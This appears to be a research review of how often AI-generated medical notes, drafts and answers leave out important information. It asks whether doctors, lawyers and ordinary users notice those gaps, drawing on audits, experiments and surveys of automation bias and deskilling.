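Skitka's students knew exactly what to watch for, had practiced responding to each kind of event, and had accurate instruments that showed them every one. Those without the aid noticed 97% of the six events that the other group's aid failed to announce. Someone reading a chatbot's answer has no fixed list of what it should contain and no gauge that shows when something is missing. Readers who notice few gaps to begin with can't get worse by anything like the 38 percentage points that separated Skitka's groups. Radiologists are in between, because they have no reliable gauge but know that they are looking for cancer.

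Omissions are also harder to notice in prose. The flight aid displayed nothing when it missed an event, but the reply about sertraline has no blank space where the warning should be. Fluent writing might reassure readers even more than a blank display would. *Augmentation or erosion* calls it plausible that confident language strengthens automation bias, but reports finding no study that tested this directly.

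The difference also affects how well people can judge what silence means. A hospital can test detection software on known cancers and tell its radiologists what share the software misses. A chatbot's coverage varies from one fact to another, and nobody can measure it without first deciding which facts an answer should include. The comparison with a silent alarm works best where a list of those facts already exists. If a pharmacist's software checks prescriptions against a database of known interactions but fails to show the alert for sertraline and ibuprofen, the pharmacist is in much the same position as Skitka's students.

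## What do AI texts leave out, and do their reviewers catch it?

Most of the figures on how often AI texts leave things out come from audits of AI scribes, programs that listen to a medical consultation and draft the clinical note. This is because researchers can count omissions only if they have a record of what the text should have included, and for a scribe's note they can use a transcript of the consultation. Few of these audits test whether the doctor who signs the note would notice what is missing.

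### Why audits disagree about omissions

Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *One note in three*, ran 142 consultations through three commercial AI scribes in the summer of 2026 and searched the 565 resulting notes for errors. They confirmed 618 errors, of which 143 (23.1%) were omissions. Earlier audits had found much larger shares. Omissions made up between 54% and 86% of errors in the three audits that Fox and colleagues compare with their own, led respectively by Biro, Anderson and Kernberg. Draper, Cox and colleagues (2025), in *Clinical AI Scribes in primary care*, tested seven scribes in England on recordings of actors playing doctor and patient, and found that 83.8% of errors were omissions.

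| Audit | How reviewers identified errors | Omissions as a share of errors |
|---|---|---|
| Biro and colleagues, first product | Residents read scripted encounters aloud, then flagged errors in the notes | 83% |
| Biro and colleagues, second product | The same | 54% |
| Anderson and colleagues, five products | Reviewers graded each note against a rubric for the case | 76.3% |
| Kernberg and colleagues, ChatGPT-4 working from transcripts | Two clinical experts checked for a list of key elements | 86.3% |
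| Draper and colleagues, seven products | Reviewers compared each summary with the transcript | 83.8% |
| Fox and colleagues, three products | AI models proposed errors, and an AI panel rejected any it could reasonably dispute | 23.1% |

Some of the spread comes from differences between products. The same reviewers judged both products that Biro and colleagues tested, and the two shares still differ by 29 percentage points. The audits also use different standards for what a note should contain.

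Draper and colleagues counted as an omission any clinical detail that came up in the consultation but not in the summary. A note should be shorter than the conversation, so this standard counts some sensible trimming as error. In the census, two AI models reviewed each alleged error with instructions to reject it if they had a defensible reason, and a third model settled disagreements. This panel upheld 24.6% of the alleged fabrications but only 6.1% of the alleged omissions. Reviewers can usually tell from a transcript whether a scribe made something up, but to call a fact missing they must also judge that it belonged in the note.

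To find out why the panel had rejected so many omissions, Fox and colleagues had an AI model re-examine 40 of them. The model classified 17 as details that weren't important enough, nine as details that kind of note didn't need, and ten as facts that appeared elsewhere in the note. It classified only three of the rejections as mistakes by the panel.

The rule about facts that appear elsewhere can matter in practice. Suppose a note mentions a penicillin allergy in the patient's history but leaves it off the allergy list. The panel would treat the allergy as recorded, but a doctor who checks only the list before prescribing would not see it. At least one widely used annotation scheme would count the allergy as missing because it isn't in the section where it belongs.

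It is also hard to judge how important an omission is. In Fox and colleagues' separate study of AI checkers, a physician grading missing facts rated a normal pulse check as useful but not critical, but said it would have been critical if the pulse had been absent. In an experiment that Fox and colleagues cite in the census, ten clinicians judged whether flagged errors in notes were genuine, and their agreement was only 0.24 on the same scale as kappa.

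Fox and colleagues then measured how much the error count depends on the strictness of the review. They had the same AI model review 1,295 alleged errors from 115 of the notes under two instructions. When told to reject any error it could reasonably dispute, the model upheld 9.3% of them. When told to uphold any error a reasonable reviewer would want corrected, it upheld 79.0%. The share of notes with at least one upheld error rose from 27.8% to 96.5%.

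Doctors seem closer to the lenient end. Two clinicians who checked samples from the census accepted nearly all the errors the panel had confirmed. But they also saw 13 alleged errors the panel had rated important and then rejected, and they judged all 13 genuine.

A scribe's error rate is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the standard used to judge errors. But strictness explains less of the disagreement about omissions than it might seem from these numbers. Omissions made up 22.3% of the errors the model upheld under the strict instruction and 28.2% under the lenient one. Accepting every alleged error would have raised the share only to 31.1%, the share in the original list, so relaxing the standard for all types of error could not have brought it near 54%.

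Much of the remaining gap probably comes from how the reviewers looked for errors. Fox and colleagues ran twelve AI searches on every note: one for omissions, one open-ended, and ten for other problems such as invented facts and wrong doses. The experts in Kernberg's audit started from a list of key elements, which works well for finding omissions but poorly for finding invented content. The scribes in the census also had no access to patient records, and they sometimes invented a name, sex or date. Without the 137 findings of that kind, omissions would make up about 30% of the errors.

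### How often a reader meets a gap that matters

The proportion of notes with an omission is a better guide to how often a doctor should expect one than the share of errors that are omissions. For a scribe that makes only two errors a year, both omissions, that share is 100%. Two very different methods gave similar proportions. Fox and colleagues confirmed at least one omission in 15.4% of their notes. In a pilot they cite, by Taylor and colleagues, physicians evaluated 356 of their own AI-drafted notes and reported accidental omissions in 18%.

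Both figures are probably too low. The census counts only omissions that the AI searches found and the panel upheld, and the pilot counts only those that the physicians noticed. If the physicians noticed one in three omissions, and no note had more than one, the true share of notes with an omission would be 54%. Any audit that relies on human readers to find omissions has this problem, because its result depends on both how often texts leave things out and how often readers notice.

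Most omissions do little harm. Draper and colleagues had four doctors rate the severity of each error on a five-point scale, where 4 meant it could alter crucial details of a patient's care and 5 meant it could be fatal. Only 5.3% of omissions scored 4 or higher, compared with 18.8% of invented statements and 17.6% of other factual errors. But omissions made up about 84% of all errors, so they still accounted for 60% of the severe ones.

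With these proportions, a doctor who looks for missing details will find many that don't matter before finding one that does, and may reasonably conclude that the search isn't worth the time. Severe omissions are also spread unevenly. In Draper and colleagues' audit, the scribes made a median of zero errors on a consultation about headaches, where the doctor gave a clear diagnosis and plan, and a median of five on a consultation about a rash, where the diagnosis was uncertain.

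The missing items include facts that a later doctor would need. Draper and colleagues list family history, smoking habits and medication details. The largest group of errors in the census concerned allergies and medicines, although this group included wrong entries as well as omissions. In one case, a patient answered the doctor's question about allergies, but the note recorded a prescription and nothing about allergies. In another, a doctor told a patient that the symptoms suggested gastroenteritis, but the note included the resulting advice and left out the diagnosis. All 53 findings of that type came from one product, which suggests a flaw in its note format.

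Other gaps arise because the software never had the information. Fox and colleagues cite a simulation of medication histories in which adding video to the audio removed almost all omissions. Facts missing from the audio are also missing from the transcript, so a doctor reviewing the note has to remember what happened in the room to notice the gap.

### Doctors' notes have gaps too

None of this shows that AI notes leave out more than the notes they replace. Neither the census nor Draper and colleagues' audit compared AI notes with notes written by doctors. Fox and colleagues' study of AI checkers did include clinician-written notes. The 53 from British consultations had 1,030 discrepancies, of which 574 (56%) were missing facts. Omissions were the most common fault in these notes too, at least when an AI auditor checked them against what the transcript established. The 56% isn't comparable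 with the census's 23.1%, because the census used a much stricter panel.

*Comparing artificial intelligence- vs clinician-authored summaries* (Shemtob, Nouri and colleagues, 2025) compared summaries of patient records by GPT-4 with summaries by doctors. Seven British family doctors wrote 70 fictional records, each covering ten visits to a practice. A different doctor and GPT-4 then received the same instruction to summarize each record in about 100 words for a clinician about to see the patient. Three other doctors rated each pair of summaries with the full record in front of them.

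Raters judged GPT-4's summaries less likely than the doctors' to omit important information. They still slightly preferred the doctors' summaries overall, scoring them 7.39 out of 10 compared with 7.00, partly because GPT-4's had more padding. Raters agreed that 91.9% of the doctors' summaries had no superfluous information, compared with only 40.5% of GPT-4's. GPT-4 may have avoided omissions partly by being less selective, which leaves a busy reader with more to read.

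The comparison has weaknesses. The raters didn't know who had written each summary, but they guessed correctly about 90% of the time, so their opinions of AI could have affected the ratings. The seven doctors who produced the records, summaries and ratings also co-authored the study. And the raters had the full record when they judged how complete the summaries were, so the study didn't test whether someone with only the summary would notice a gap.

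Even so, the result is a reason not to judge reliance on AI only by how often readers catch omissions. GPT-4 was already competitive on this task in the winter of 2023–24, and models have improved a great deal since. If an AI summary has fewer gaps than a doctor's, a reader who notices none of the gaps could still end up better informed.

### Summaries, medical answers and replies to patients

Omissions also outnumber inventions when AI summarizes existing records. Kahl, Frieden and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review*, collected comments from ten physicians on 147 AI summaries of patient charts. The physicians mentioned missing information 46 times and invented or wrong information five times. One physician noted that a summary omitted a patient's evaluation for a kidney transplant, although it was mentioned in one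 of the notes the AI had summarized.

The tool used the original GPT-4 from March 2023 and could handle only 8,192 tokens, or several thousand words, at a time. Another 27 comments concerned limits of this kind, including a complaint that the summary had covered only two notes. Current models can read far longer records, so length limits should cause fewer omissions now. Such limits don't explain the transplant case, where the AI had the relevant note and left the fact out.

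These physicians could open the original notes, and they had reason to look for problems because they were evaluating the tool before its release. Their comments show that doctors sometimes notice omissions, but not what share they catch, because nobody had established how many omissions the summaries contained. There was also no group working without AI for comparison. Kahl and colleagues found that some physicians rated a summary positively and then described a shortcoming in their written comments, so a hospital that collected only the ratings would have missed those complaints.

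The share of answers to patients' questions that count as incomplete again depends heavily on the standard. DeLucia and colleagues examined two collections of answers. In the first, clinicians had reviewed 540 answers from five AI models to questions about pregnancy and young adults' mental health, and 34% were incomplete, meaning they had an omission that could cause at least moderate harm. In the second, 77% of 1,281 answers were incomplete, meaning they met fewer than 75% of the criteria that clinicians had written for the question.

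The second figure is less alarming than it looks, because the benchmark itself supplies those answers as "ideal". If three-quarters of them fail, the checklist probably includes more than a single reply would normally contain. DeLucia and colleagues also gave every criterion equal weight, so a missing warning counted no more than a missing courtesy. The 34% is closer to what a patient should worry about, but it overstates the risk with current models because that collection included models as old as Llama 2.

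AI drafts of replies to patients can fail because the software has too little information about the patient. Patient Care Online's *AI Drafts for Patient Portal Replies* (2026) describes a Dartmouth-led analysis of more than 146,000 conversations between patients and primary care practices. The AI drafts often missed clinical context and needed a physician's edits. For example, a draft can give sound general advice about a new rash but leave out that the antibiotic the patient started last week may have caused it.

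### Physicians reviewing flawed drafts

The safety case for these tools relies on the person who reviews their output. Fox and colleagues explain that in Great Britain, a scribe that summarizes a consultation doesn't count as a medical device because a clinician reviews the summary. Their census didn't measure how well that review works. The most direct evidence comes from *Opportunities and risks of artificial intelligence in patient portal messaging in primary care* (Biro and colleagues, 2025), an experiment on replies to patients.

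According to PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, 20 primary care physicians from 13 clinics read 18 patient messages, each with an AI-drafted reply that they could edit before "sending" it. Four of the drafts were flawed. Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* describes the flaws:

- The first draft misspelled the name of a medicine.
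- The second gave outdated advice about COVID-19 vaccination.
- The third failed to recognize urgent signs of a possible blood clot.
- The fourth treated a child's symptoms as a stomach bug when they pointed to diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes.

On average, the physicians missed the problem in two-thirds of the flawed drafts. Each flaw was missed by at least 13 of the 20, and only one physician corrected all four.

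Between 35% and 45% of the physicians sent each flawed draft unedited. Since at least 65% missed each flaw, at least one physician in five must have edited the draft and left the flaw in. A hospital that took edits as proof of careful review would therefore overestimate how carefully its physicians check drafts, because a physician can soften the tone or add a greeting without considering whether the child needs to go to the emergency room.

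Fox and colleagues cite this experiment as a sign that people, unlike AI checkers, catch omissions about as often as factual errors, but it is too small to settle this. Medical Economics reports that five physicians flagged the missed ketoacidosis, and the overall average implies that about seven caught each of the other three flaws. Physicians therefore made roughly 12 catches out of 40 for the two missed emergencies and 14 out of 40 for the two factual errors. Even if all 80 decisions were independent, the 95% confidence interval for the difference would run from a catch rate about 15 percentage points higher for omissions to one about 26 points higher for factual errors.

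There were also only two drafts of each kind. Outdated vaccine advice is hard to spot for a physician who hasn't kept up with the guidance, and a misspelled drug name is easy to miss. The result of the comparison could have been quite different with a more glaring factual error, such as a tenfold overdose.

The missed emergencies also involved more than an omission. The draft about the child left out the instruction to seek urgent care, but it also gave a stomach virus as the explanation, so physicians had a specific claim to question. They might have done worse on a reply whose only flaw was a missing warning, like the answer about sertraline that doesn't mention ibuprofen. But the wrong diagnosis was plausible, and it may have reassured some physicians who would have thought of diabetes without it. An experiment could separate these effects by giving some reviewers the original draft and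 others the same draft with no diagnosis.

The physicians had the patient's message, which described the symptoms, so they didn't need to guess what the AI had seen. Neither Medical Economics nor PcMED Project mentions any warning that some drafts contained flaws. A test of such a warning would also have to count unnecessary corrections to the 14 drafts without planted flaws.

All 20 physicians worked with AI drafts, so the experiment can't show that AI caused the misses. A physician writing without a draft might also mistake the child's illness for a stomach bug. Biro and colleagues suggest that the many sound drafts made the physicians less vigilant. The survey afterward fits that explanation, since 90% said they trusted the AI and 75% thought the drafts were safe to use, but it doesn't show what the same physicians would have noticed without the drafts. To test that, researchers would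 need a second group to answer the same 18 messages from scratch, then count how many of its replies sent the child to the hospital.

### When finding errors is the whole job

Doctors can do much better when their only task is to find errors. *Agentic artificial intelligence in radiology workflow* describes an experiment in which Gertz and colleagues planted errors in a set of 200 radiology reports. The errors included omissions, insertions, spelling mistakes and mix-ups between left and right. Senior radiologists caught 89.3% of them, and less senior radiologists and residents caught 80.0%.

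The difference from Biro's experiment can't all be credited to the instructions, because the published rates combine omissions with errors that are easier to notice, such as a misspelled word or a report that describes a fracture of the left wrist in one paragraph and the right wrist in the next. The rates therefore don't show how many omissions the radiologists caught. Some omissions are also easy to notice because they leave a broken sentence. A reader would notice "the lungs are" followed by a full stop, but "There is evidence of fracture" reads smoothly even if the word "no" has dropped out.

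The radiologists worked without AI help, but their results can't serve as the missing comparison group for Biro's physicians because the texts, the errors and the task were all different. The results do give a reason to doubt that doctors are incapable of careful review. Biro's physicians had to answer patients, and checking the draft was only part of that job. The fastest human reader in Gertz's experiment spent about 25 seconds on a report. At that speed, checking 18 messages would take less than eight minutes, although judging whether a patient needs urgent care may take longer than proofreading.

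### Legal drafts and the law that isn't cited

Legal rules already rely on reviewers to catch AI's mistakes. New York's model court rule on AI, which individual judges can adopt, requires lawyers and people representing themselves to review AI-assisted filings carefully and ensure that they contain no fabricated cases, statutes or other material. Looking up every citation satisfies the ban on fabricated material but, as Williams points out, doesn't reveal a binding decision that the brief left out.

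Such gaps seem to occur in practice. Williams cites a New York judge who called the neglect of controlling appellate decisions a major problem in AI-generated filings. How often this happens is unknown. The studies Williams reviews count wrong or unsupported answers, which made up 17% to 33% of answers from commercial legal research tools. Some of those answers may have been wrong because the tool missed a case. None of the studies measured how likely a lawyer is to catch such an error before filing.

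Deleting a legal authority from a brief would be a good way to test whether reviewers notice omissions. Researchers could take a sound brief, remove a binding precedent and every argument that depends on it, and ask lawyers from inside and outside that area of law to review the result.

People who represent themselves would probably find it hardest to notice what is missing. They have the same duty to review wherever a judge adopts the model rule, but they have less reason to know that a binding precedent exists. Williams found no research on whether they can judge the quality of AI-written legal documents.

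## Do people look beyond an AI answer, and would their checks reveal a gap?

People who don't know what an answer should contain can still find a missing fact if they check the answer. They can reread it, open the pages it cites, ask the chatbot again, or search for the topic themselves. Any of these checks can catch a false statement, but some are much better than others at revealing an omission.

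### Four checks on one answer

The woman with the bad knee got an answer about sertraline that leaves out its interaction with ibuprofen. Suppose the answer cites a health website for its statement that nausea is common at first.

| Check | What she does | When it exposes the missing warning |
|---|---|---|
| Rereading | Reads the reply again | If she already expects an answer about a new drug to cover interactions |
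| Opening a citation | Follows the link next to the sentence about nausea | If the page also covers interactions and she reads that far |
| Asking again | Puts the same question to the chatbot a second time | If the second reply happens to include the warning |
| Searching independently | Looks up sertraline on a pharmacy or health website | If she reads a page with a section on other medicines |

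Opening a citation is a good way to catch errors. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026) points to growing evidence that citations often don't support the claims next to them. But if she opens a page that confirms the sentence about nausea, she won't learn anything about ibuprofen unless she keeps reading. If the website covers interactions on a separate page, she could verify every sentence of the reply without seeing the warning.

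Citations also show only part of what a chatbot found. *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) reports that in records of real use, chatbots cited between 1.7% and 34.0% of the pages their searches returned, depending on the platform. Many of the uncited pages may have been irrelevant or repetitive, but a reader who opens every citation still can't tell whether one of them contained the warning.

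Asking again helps less when the replies are similar. Suppose half of the chatbot's replies mention the interaction. Two independent replies would both leave it out only a quarter of the time, but if the second always repeated the first, both would leave it out half of the time and asking again would be useless. Ghosh and colleagues note that popular chatbots tend to answer the same question alike, even when different companies made them. In one of their examples, many models asked for a metaphor about time gave one of just two answers. Metaphors are very different from drug safety, but this similarity is a reason not to treat a second chatbot as an independent opinion.

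She could also ask the chatbot what its first reply left out, but this works only if the chatbot is good at finding omissions. Asking whether sertraline is safe with ibuprofen would probably work better, but she would have to have already thought that the two might interact.

An independent search can help because someone else has decided what a page about sertraline should cover. A heading such as "Taking sertraline with other medicines" can prompt her to think of ibuprofen. She is also likely to see different sources. *From Prompt to Recommendation* (2026) cites an audit by Grossman and colleagues that found little overlap between the sources used by Google Search, Google's AI summaries and its Gemini chatbot. But if she searches only for "sertraline nausea", she may find pages with the same gap as the reply.

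A check helps only if people make it and it leads them to the missing fact. For example, an AI answer might leave out a warning that appears on a page it cites. If one reader in ten opened that page, and one in three of those read as far as the warning, only about 3% of readers would find it. Researchers have good data on how often people open sources, but very little on what those readers then find.

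### How often people open a source

The best evidence comes from AI Overviews, the summaries that Google displays on many search pages, usually above the links. In *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (2026), Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues examined the March 2025 browsing records of 900 American adults. About 18% of their searches produced an AI Overview. People clicked on a source cited in the overview in about 1% of visits to pages that had one. They clicked on an ordinary search result in 8% of these visits, compared with 15% of visits to pages without an overview. They ended their browsing session after 26% of visits to pages with an overview, compared with 16% of visits to pages without one.

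Google objected that the study had "a flawed methodology and skewed queryset", according to PPC Land's *Google disputes Pew study showing AI Overviews reduce clicks by half*. The researchers loaded the search pages again in April to see which had overviews, so they may have misclassified some of the March searches. They also counted clicks on only the first three cited sources. A larger problem is that Google shows overviews more often for certain searches, such as questions, which may need fewer clicks anyway. The differences between pages with and without overviews remained when the researchers controlled for the length and form of the search, but these controls can't capture everything a person wanted to know.

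A randomized experiment avoids that last problem. Agarwal and Sen (2026), in *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, recruited more than 1,000 people who installed a browser extension for two weeks. For 374 of them, the extension removed every AI Overview and moved the other results up to fill the space. Another 396 used Google as usual. The researchers compared the two groups on searches that triggered an overview, including those where the extension removed it.

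People who saw the overviews averaged 0.38 clicks to outside websites per search, while people whose overviews were hidden averaged 0.61. When overviews were shown, 72% of searches led to no outside click, compared with 54% when they were hidden. The two groups behaved about the same on searches that didn't trigger an overview, which is good evidence that the overviews caused the difference.

So AI summaries lead people to open fewer sources, but even without a summary, more than half of these searches ended with no outside click. Someone who reads only the short previews under each link may also miss the warning about ibuprofen.

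People who clicked through to websites were no more thorough after seeing an overview. In a later account of the research for the website ProMarket, Agarwal and Sen report that both groups spent about as long on the websites they opened and left them as quickly. Only about 8% of all clicks were on citations inside the overviews. Hiding the overviews made no difference to how people rated the quality of their results or how easily they found information, even though people who saw the overviews opened fewer sources.

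Clicking fewer links matters more when the summaries leave things out. Chapekis and colleagues cite an audit by Hu and colleagues, which found AI Overviews on 84% of result pages for searches about baby care and pregnancy. These summaries often lacked medical warnings. The audit didn't study readers, so it doesn't show how many parents found the warnings elsewhere.

People may also check less than usual because they are searching for something trivial. Ouyang and Narechania (2026), in *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, gave 12 students a reason to check by asking them to judge the accuracy of answers from nine AI systems. The students used ChatGPT's references the most, but hovered over only about 22% of them and clicked on about 12%. They mostly rated their satisfaction with the answers above 4 out of 5. The sample is tiny, and students who already knew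 the answer to a question, such as why leaves change color, had little reason to open a source. Still, asking the students to evaluate the answers was not enough to make them open most of the references.

### What people report about their own checking

Surveys can ask about checks that leave no trace in a browser, such as thinking an answer through. Hao-Ping Lee and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking*, surveyed 319 knowledge workers, people whose jobs mainly involve handling information, about 936 occasions when they had used AI at work. Akgun and Toker (2026), in *When Does GenAI Use Support Critical Thinking?*, explain that the survey separated three kinds of confidence:

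- Workers with more confidence in the AI's ability to do the task reported less critical thinking.
- Workers with more confidence in their own ability to do the task without AI reported more.
- Workers with more confidence in their ability to evaluate the AI's output also reported more.

General trust in AI was not a significant predictor. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) notes that workers also described a shift from "doing" to "overseeing". This shift makes their oversight more important, because someone overseeing an AI draft can approve it without deciding what belongs in the report, which they would have to do if they wrote it from scratch.

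The survey doesn't show that confidence in AI causes people to think less. Workers may feel most confident in AI on simple tasks, such as rewording an email, which need less thought anyway. Workers also rated both their own confidence and their own thinking, so someone who likes to see themselves as careful may have chosen ratings that fit that image.

Self-reported critical thinking is also a poor measure of whether people notice omissions. A worker who carefully rereads every sentence could honestly report a lot of critical thinking and still miss what the draft left out. Confidence in one's own judgment isn't a good measure either, since people in Gehlbach's school experiment who read half of the arguments felt just as competent to decide as those who read all of them.

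What people say about their AI use can also differ from what they do. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (Rismanchian, Uzun and colleagues, 2026) contrasts student surveys, which found little change in reported cheating after ChatGPT's release, with records from ALEKS, an online mathematics platform. Over nearly three years, the time students spent on word problems, which they can paste into a chatbot, fell relative to time spent on interactive graph problems. The drop was 27% among college students and 31% among high school students. On placement tests, the drop was smaller and appeared only when nobody was supervising.

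The surveys and the records measured different things, because a student can use AI to finish homework faster without considering it cheating. Self-reports of checking are ambiguous too. A worker who says they "checked" an AI answer may have opened five sources or read the answer twice. Unless researchers ask which, they can't distinguish a check that might reveal an omission from one that almost certainly wouldn't.

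### Learning from a search engine or a chatbot

An independent search exposes people to material a chatbot might leave out, but only if they explore. In *Learning by Chatting?*, Mittal, Blodgett and Liao (2026) randomly assigned people to learn about nutrition and meal planning with either ChatGPT or Google for eight days. The Google group turned off AI Overviews. Everyone spent at least ten minutes a day on a given subtopic, wrote a diary entry about how they looked for information, and took a test at the end.

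| What the diary entry described | ChatGPT (98 entries) | Google (140 entries) |
|---|---|---|
| Starting with a narrow question | 33% | 4% |
| Browsing without a specific question | 9% | 44% |
| Choosing information by the credibility of its source | 0% | 31% |
| Checking information against another source | 3% | 19% |
| Taking away general principles | 66% | 97% |
| Taking away a product, such as a meal plan | 47% | 6% |

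Browsing may matter most for catching omissions, since people can come across facts they didn't know they needed. The ChatGPT group often asked for advice tailored to their height, weight or goals. One participant asked a general question but got a personalized answer because ChatGPT had saved details from the day before.

These percentages count what people wrote in their diaries, so they may leave out checks that someone made but didn't mention. Mittal and colleagues warn against treating the percentages as precise measurements. The groups also had different opportunities, because a Google user has to choose between sources to learn anything, while a ChatGPT user can get a full answer without seeing a source.

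The test results point in the same direction, but the evidence is weak. The ChatGPT group scored 11.62 on average and the Google group 12.86, a difference that was not statistically significant. Only 14 of the 40 people assigned to ChatGPT and 21 of the 40 assigned to Google completed the study, and those who finished may have differed between the groups.

The largest differences were on two questions that required people to apply or evaluate what they had learned. 57% of the ChatGPT group and 95% of the Google group correctly answered a question about reading a nutrition label, although the groups had done about equally well on the same question beforehand. On a question comparing animal and plant protein, 21% of the ChatGPT group and 57% of the Google group answered correctly. Neither difference would remain statistically significant after a strict correction for comparing nine questions.

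Responses to the protein question still suggest how an omission in AI answers could become a gap in someone's knowledge. Participants wrote that ChatGPT suggested meat by default, and one complained that it "automatically assumes that everyone eats meat". Another wanted to see a real nutrition label, and some went to Google or their own pantry for examples. These participants could notice what was missing because they already knew what they wanted. The study didn't count the gaps that participants failed to notice, so it can't show whether the Google group noticed more.

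A much larger experiment found that AI answers can broaden what people see. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking News Out of the Filter Bubble*, studied 37,561 readers who searched The Washington Post's website in the fall of 2024. All searched the same archive, but some also saw an AI answer above the usual results, citing up to five articles. Readers with AI answers searched 29% more often, so they opened 6% more articles overall despite opening 18% fewer per search. On a measure of how widely each reader's consumption was spread across subjects, the average rose from 4.6 topics to 5.6.

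But that measure can't detect omissions. The researchers counted an AI answer as information consumed whether or not the reader finished it, and they identified its topics from the articles it cited, not from its text. If an article about a new drug included a safety warning that the AI answer left out, the reader would get credit for the same topics as if the answer had included it. When the researchers counted only the articles that people opened, individual readers' range of topics no longer differed significantly between the groups. The researchers acknowledge that summaries can leave out qualifications or hide disagreement.

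The two experiments don't necessarily conflict. The newspaper's readers kept the ordinary results and also got links to its reporting, while Mittal's ChatGPT group had to give up search for the task. People could see more when they use AI in addition to searching and less when they use it instead. The newspaper experiment also didn't measure whether readers met more viewpoints on one topic, which is different from covering more topics.

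### Accepting an answer that thinking could correct

People sometimes fail to question an AI answer even when they could check it without an outside source. Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, call this "cognitive surrender", which means adopting an AI's answer with little scrutiny and treating it as one's own judgment. They distinguish it from cognitive offloading, where the person keeps thinking about the problem.

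In the first experiment, 359 people tried to solve seven short puzzles that each have a tempting wrong answer. In a classic puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. How much does the ball cost? Most people think of 10 cents, but the answer is 5 cents. Some participants worked alone, while others could consult a chatbot. The researchers had secretly set it up to give the right answer on some puzzles, chosen at random, and the tempting wrong answer on the rest.

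Participants with access to the chatbot consulted it on just over half of the puzzles. When it gave them a wrong answer, they followed it 79.8% of the time. People working alone got 45.8% of the puzzles right. With the chatbot available, they got 71.0% right on puzzles where it gave correct answers and 31.5% where it gave wrong ones.

The 79.8% figure overstates how much the chatbot misled people, because many of them would have given the same wrong answers anyway. The drop in accuracy from 45.8% to 31.5% is a better measure of the harm. Access to the chatbot also did not make people less accurate overall. If the chatbot's right and wrong answers were equally common, people's average accuracy with it was about 51%, slightly better than when they worked alone.

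Still, many participants missed the mistakes even though they had everything they needed to catch them. They also reported more confidence than people working alone (77% compared with 65%), although the chatbot was wrong about half the time. In a later experiment, paying people for correct answers and telling them after each puzzle whether they were right did not eliminate the pattern.

These tests used wrong answers, so they tell us more about people's willingness to check than about their ability to find omissions. Someone can work out the price of the ball by doing the arithmetic, but a reader can't discover a drug interaction they have never heard of just by thinking about the reply on sertraline. A person who accepts an AI answer without thinking it through would probably miss both errors and omissions, while someone who thinks hard but doesn't look elsewhere would catch only the errors.

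### Fewer people say "I don't know"

People have to realize that they might not know enough before they will look for a missing fact. In July 2026, news reports described a loss of that awareness among people using AI. Constantin (2026), in *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident*, reported that access to AI cut "I don't know" answers from 44% to 3% and accuracy from 27% to 9%.

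Those reports are based on *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026). Across five experiments, the researchers asked 3,132 people six questions about small visual details in films, such as the color of a turtle in an animated version of *Momo*. They chose details that people rarely write about online, so that an AI trained mainly on text would probably invent an answer. The model they used, Step 3.5 Flash, got these questions wrong almost every time. Participants could always decline to answer.

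The table gives the share of "I don't know" responses, including blank or meaningless ones, when accuracy earned no money.

| Experiment | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| 1a: participants could ask the AI directly | 36% | 6% |
| 1b: participants could see a wrong answer saved from the first experiment | 44% | 3% |
| 2: participants also rated their confidence | 17% | 1% |
| 3: no confidence ratings | 32% | 2% |
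| 4: the AI's answer appeared automatically | 35% | 1% |

The headline fall from 44% to 3% was therefore the largest of the five, and it comes from one experiment, while the accuracy figures, 27.5% and 9.2%, combine several. But the pattern appeared every time, including when people hadn't asked for the AI's advice. The groups with AI answered more questions but gave fewer correct answers, so some people must have dropped answers they would otherwise have gotten right.

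The accuracy figures don't show how AI usually affects people's answers, because the researchers deliberately chose questions that their model would get wrong. More advanced models, including GPT-5.5, often answered most of the questions correctly.

Marcoccia and colleagues argue that the fall in "I don't know" answers can't be sensible delegation, because the advice was usually wrong. But the participants didn't know that. Someone whose chatbot normally gets film trivia right has good reason to trust it about a turtle. Trusting the AI led to wrong answers here, but that doesn't make it foolish. The researchers acknowledge that they haven't tested whether "I don't know" answers fall as much when AI advice is usually right.

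Financial incentives helped a little. In the third experiment, some participants gained 10 cents for a correct answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and got nothing for declining to answer. Among those with AI, the share of "I don't know" responses rose from 2% to 8% and accuracy from 11% to 16%. They also asked the AI for advice less often. The researchers didn't record whether anyone looked for the answer elsewhere, so the improvement may have come from independent searching or from ignoring the AI.

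The film questions each had one short answer, which the AI could get wrong but could hardly leave incomplete. A true but incomplete answer might satisfy readers even more easily than a false one. To test this, researchers could ask people what a patient taking ibuprofen should know before starting sertraline, and show some of them an AI answer that leaves out the interaction between the two drugs. They could then record how many people say they need more information, which checks they make, and how many find the missing warning.

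## Does the ability decline when people later work without AI?

People who check less when they have an AI answer might check as carefully as ever without one. Even when researchers test people without AI, a low score has several possible explanations. A doctor may have lost a skill through lack of use. A student who studied algebra with a chatbot may never have learned it. Others may still be able to do the work but try less hard, perhaps only for a few minutes.

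*When AI performs, what remains?* (Riva, La Rocca and colleagues, 2026) reviews research on what people retain after using AI. It uses two terms from a paper on medical education: "deskilling" for the loss of an existing skill and "never-skilling" for the failure to acquire one. Neither term covers a drop in effort, which may reverse without retraining.

### Experienced doctors on days without AI

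The closest real-world evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor moves a camera through the bowel to look for adenomas and other growths. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centers that in late 2021 introduced AI software to mark possible growths. The centers then used the software on some dates but not others, so the same doctors regularly worked without it. The researchers compared 795 colonoscopies from the three months before the software was introduced with 648 done without it in the three months after.

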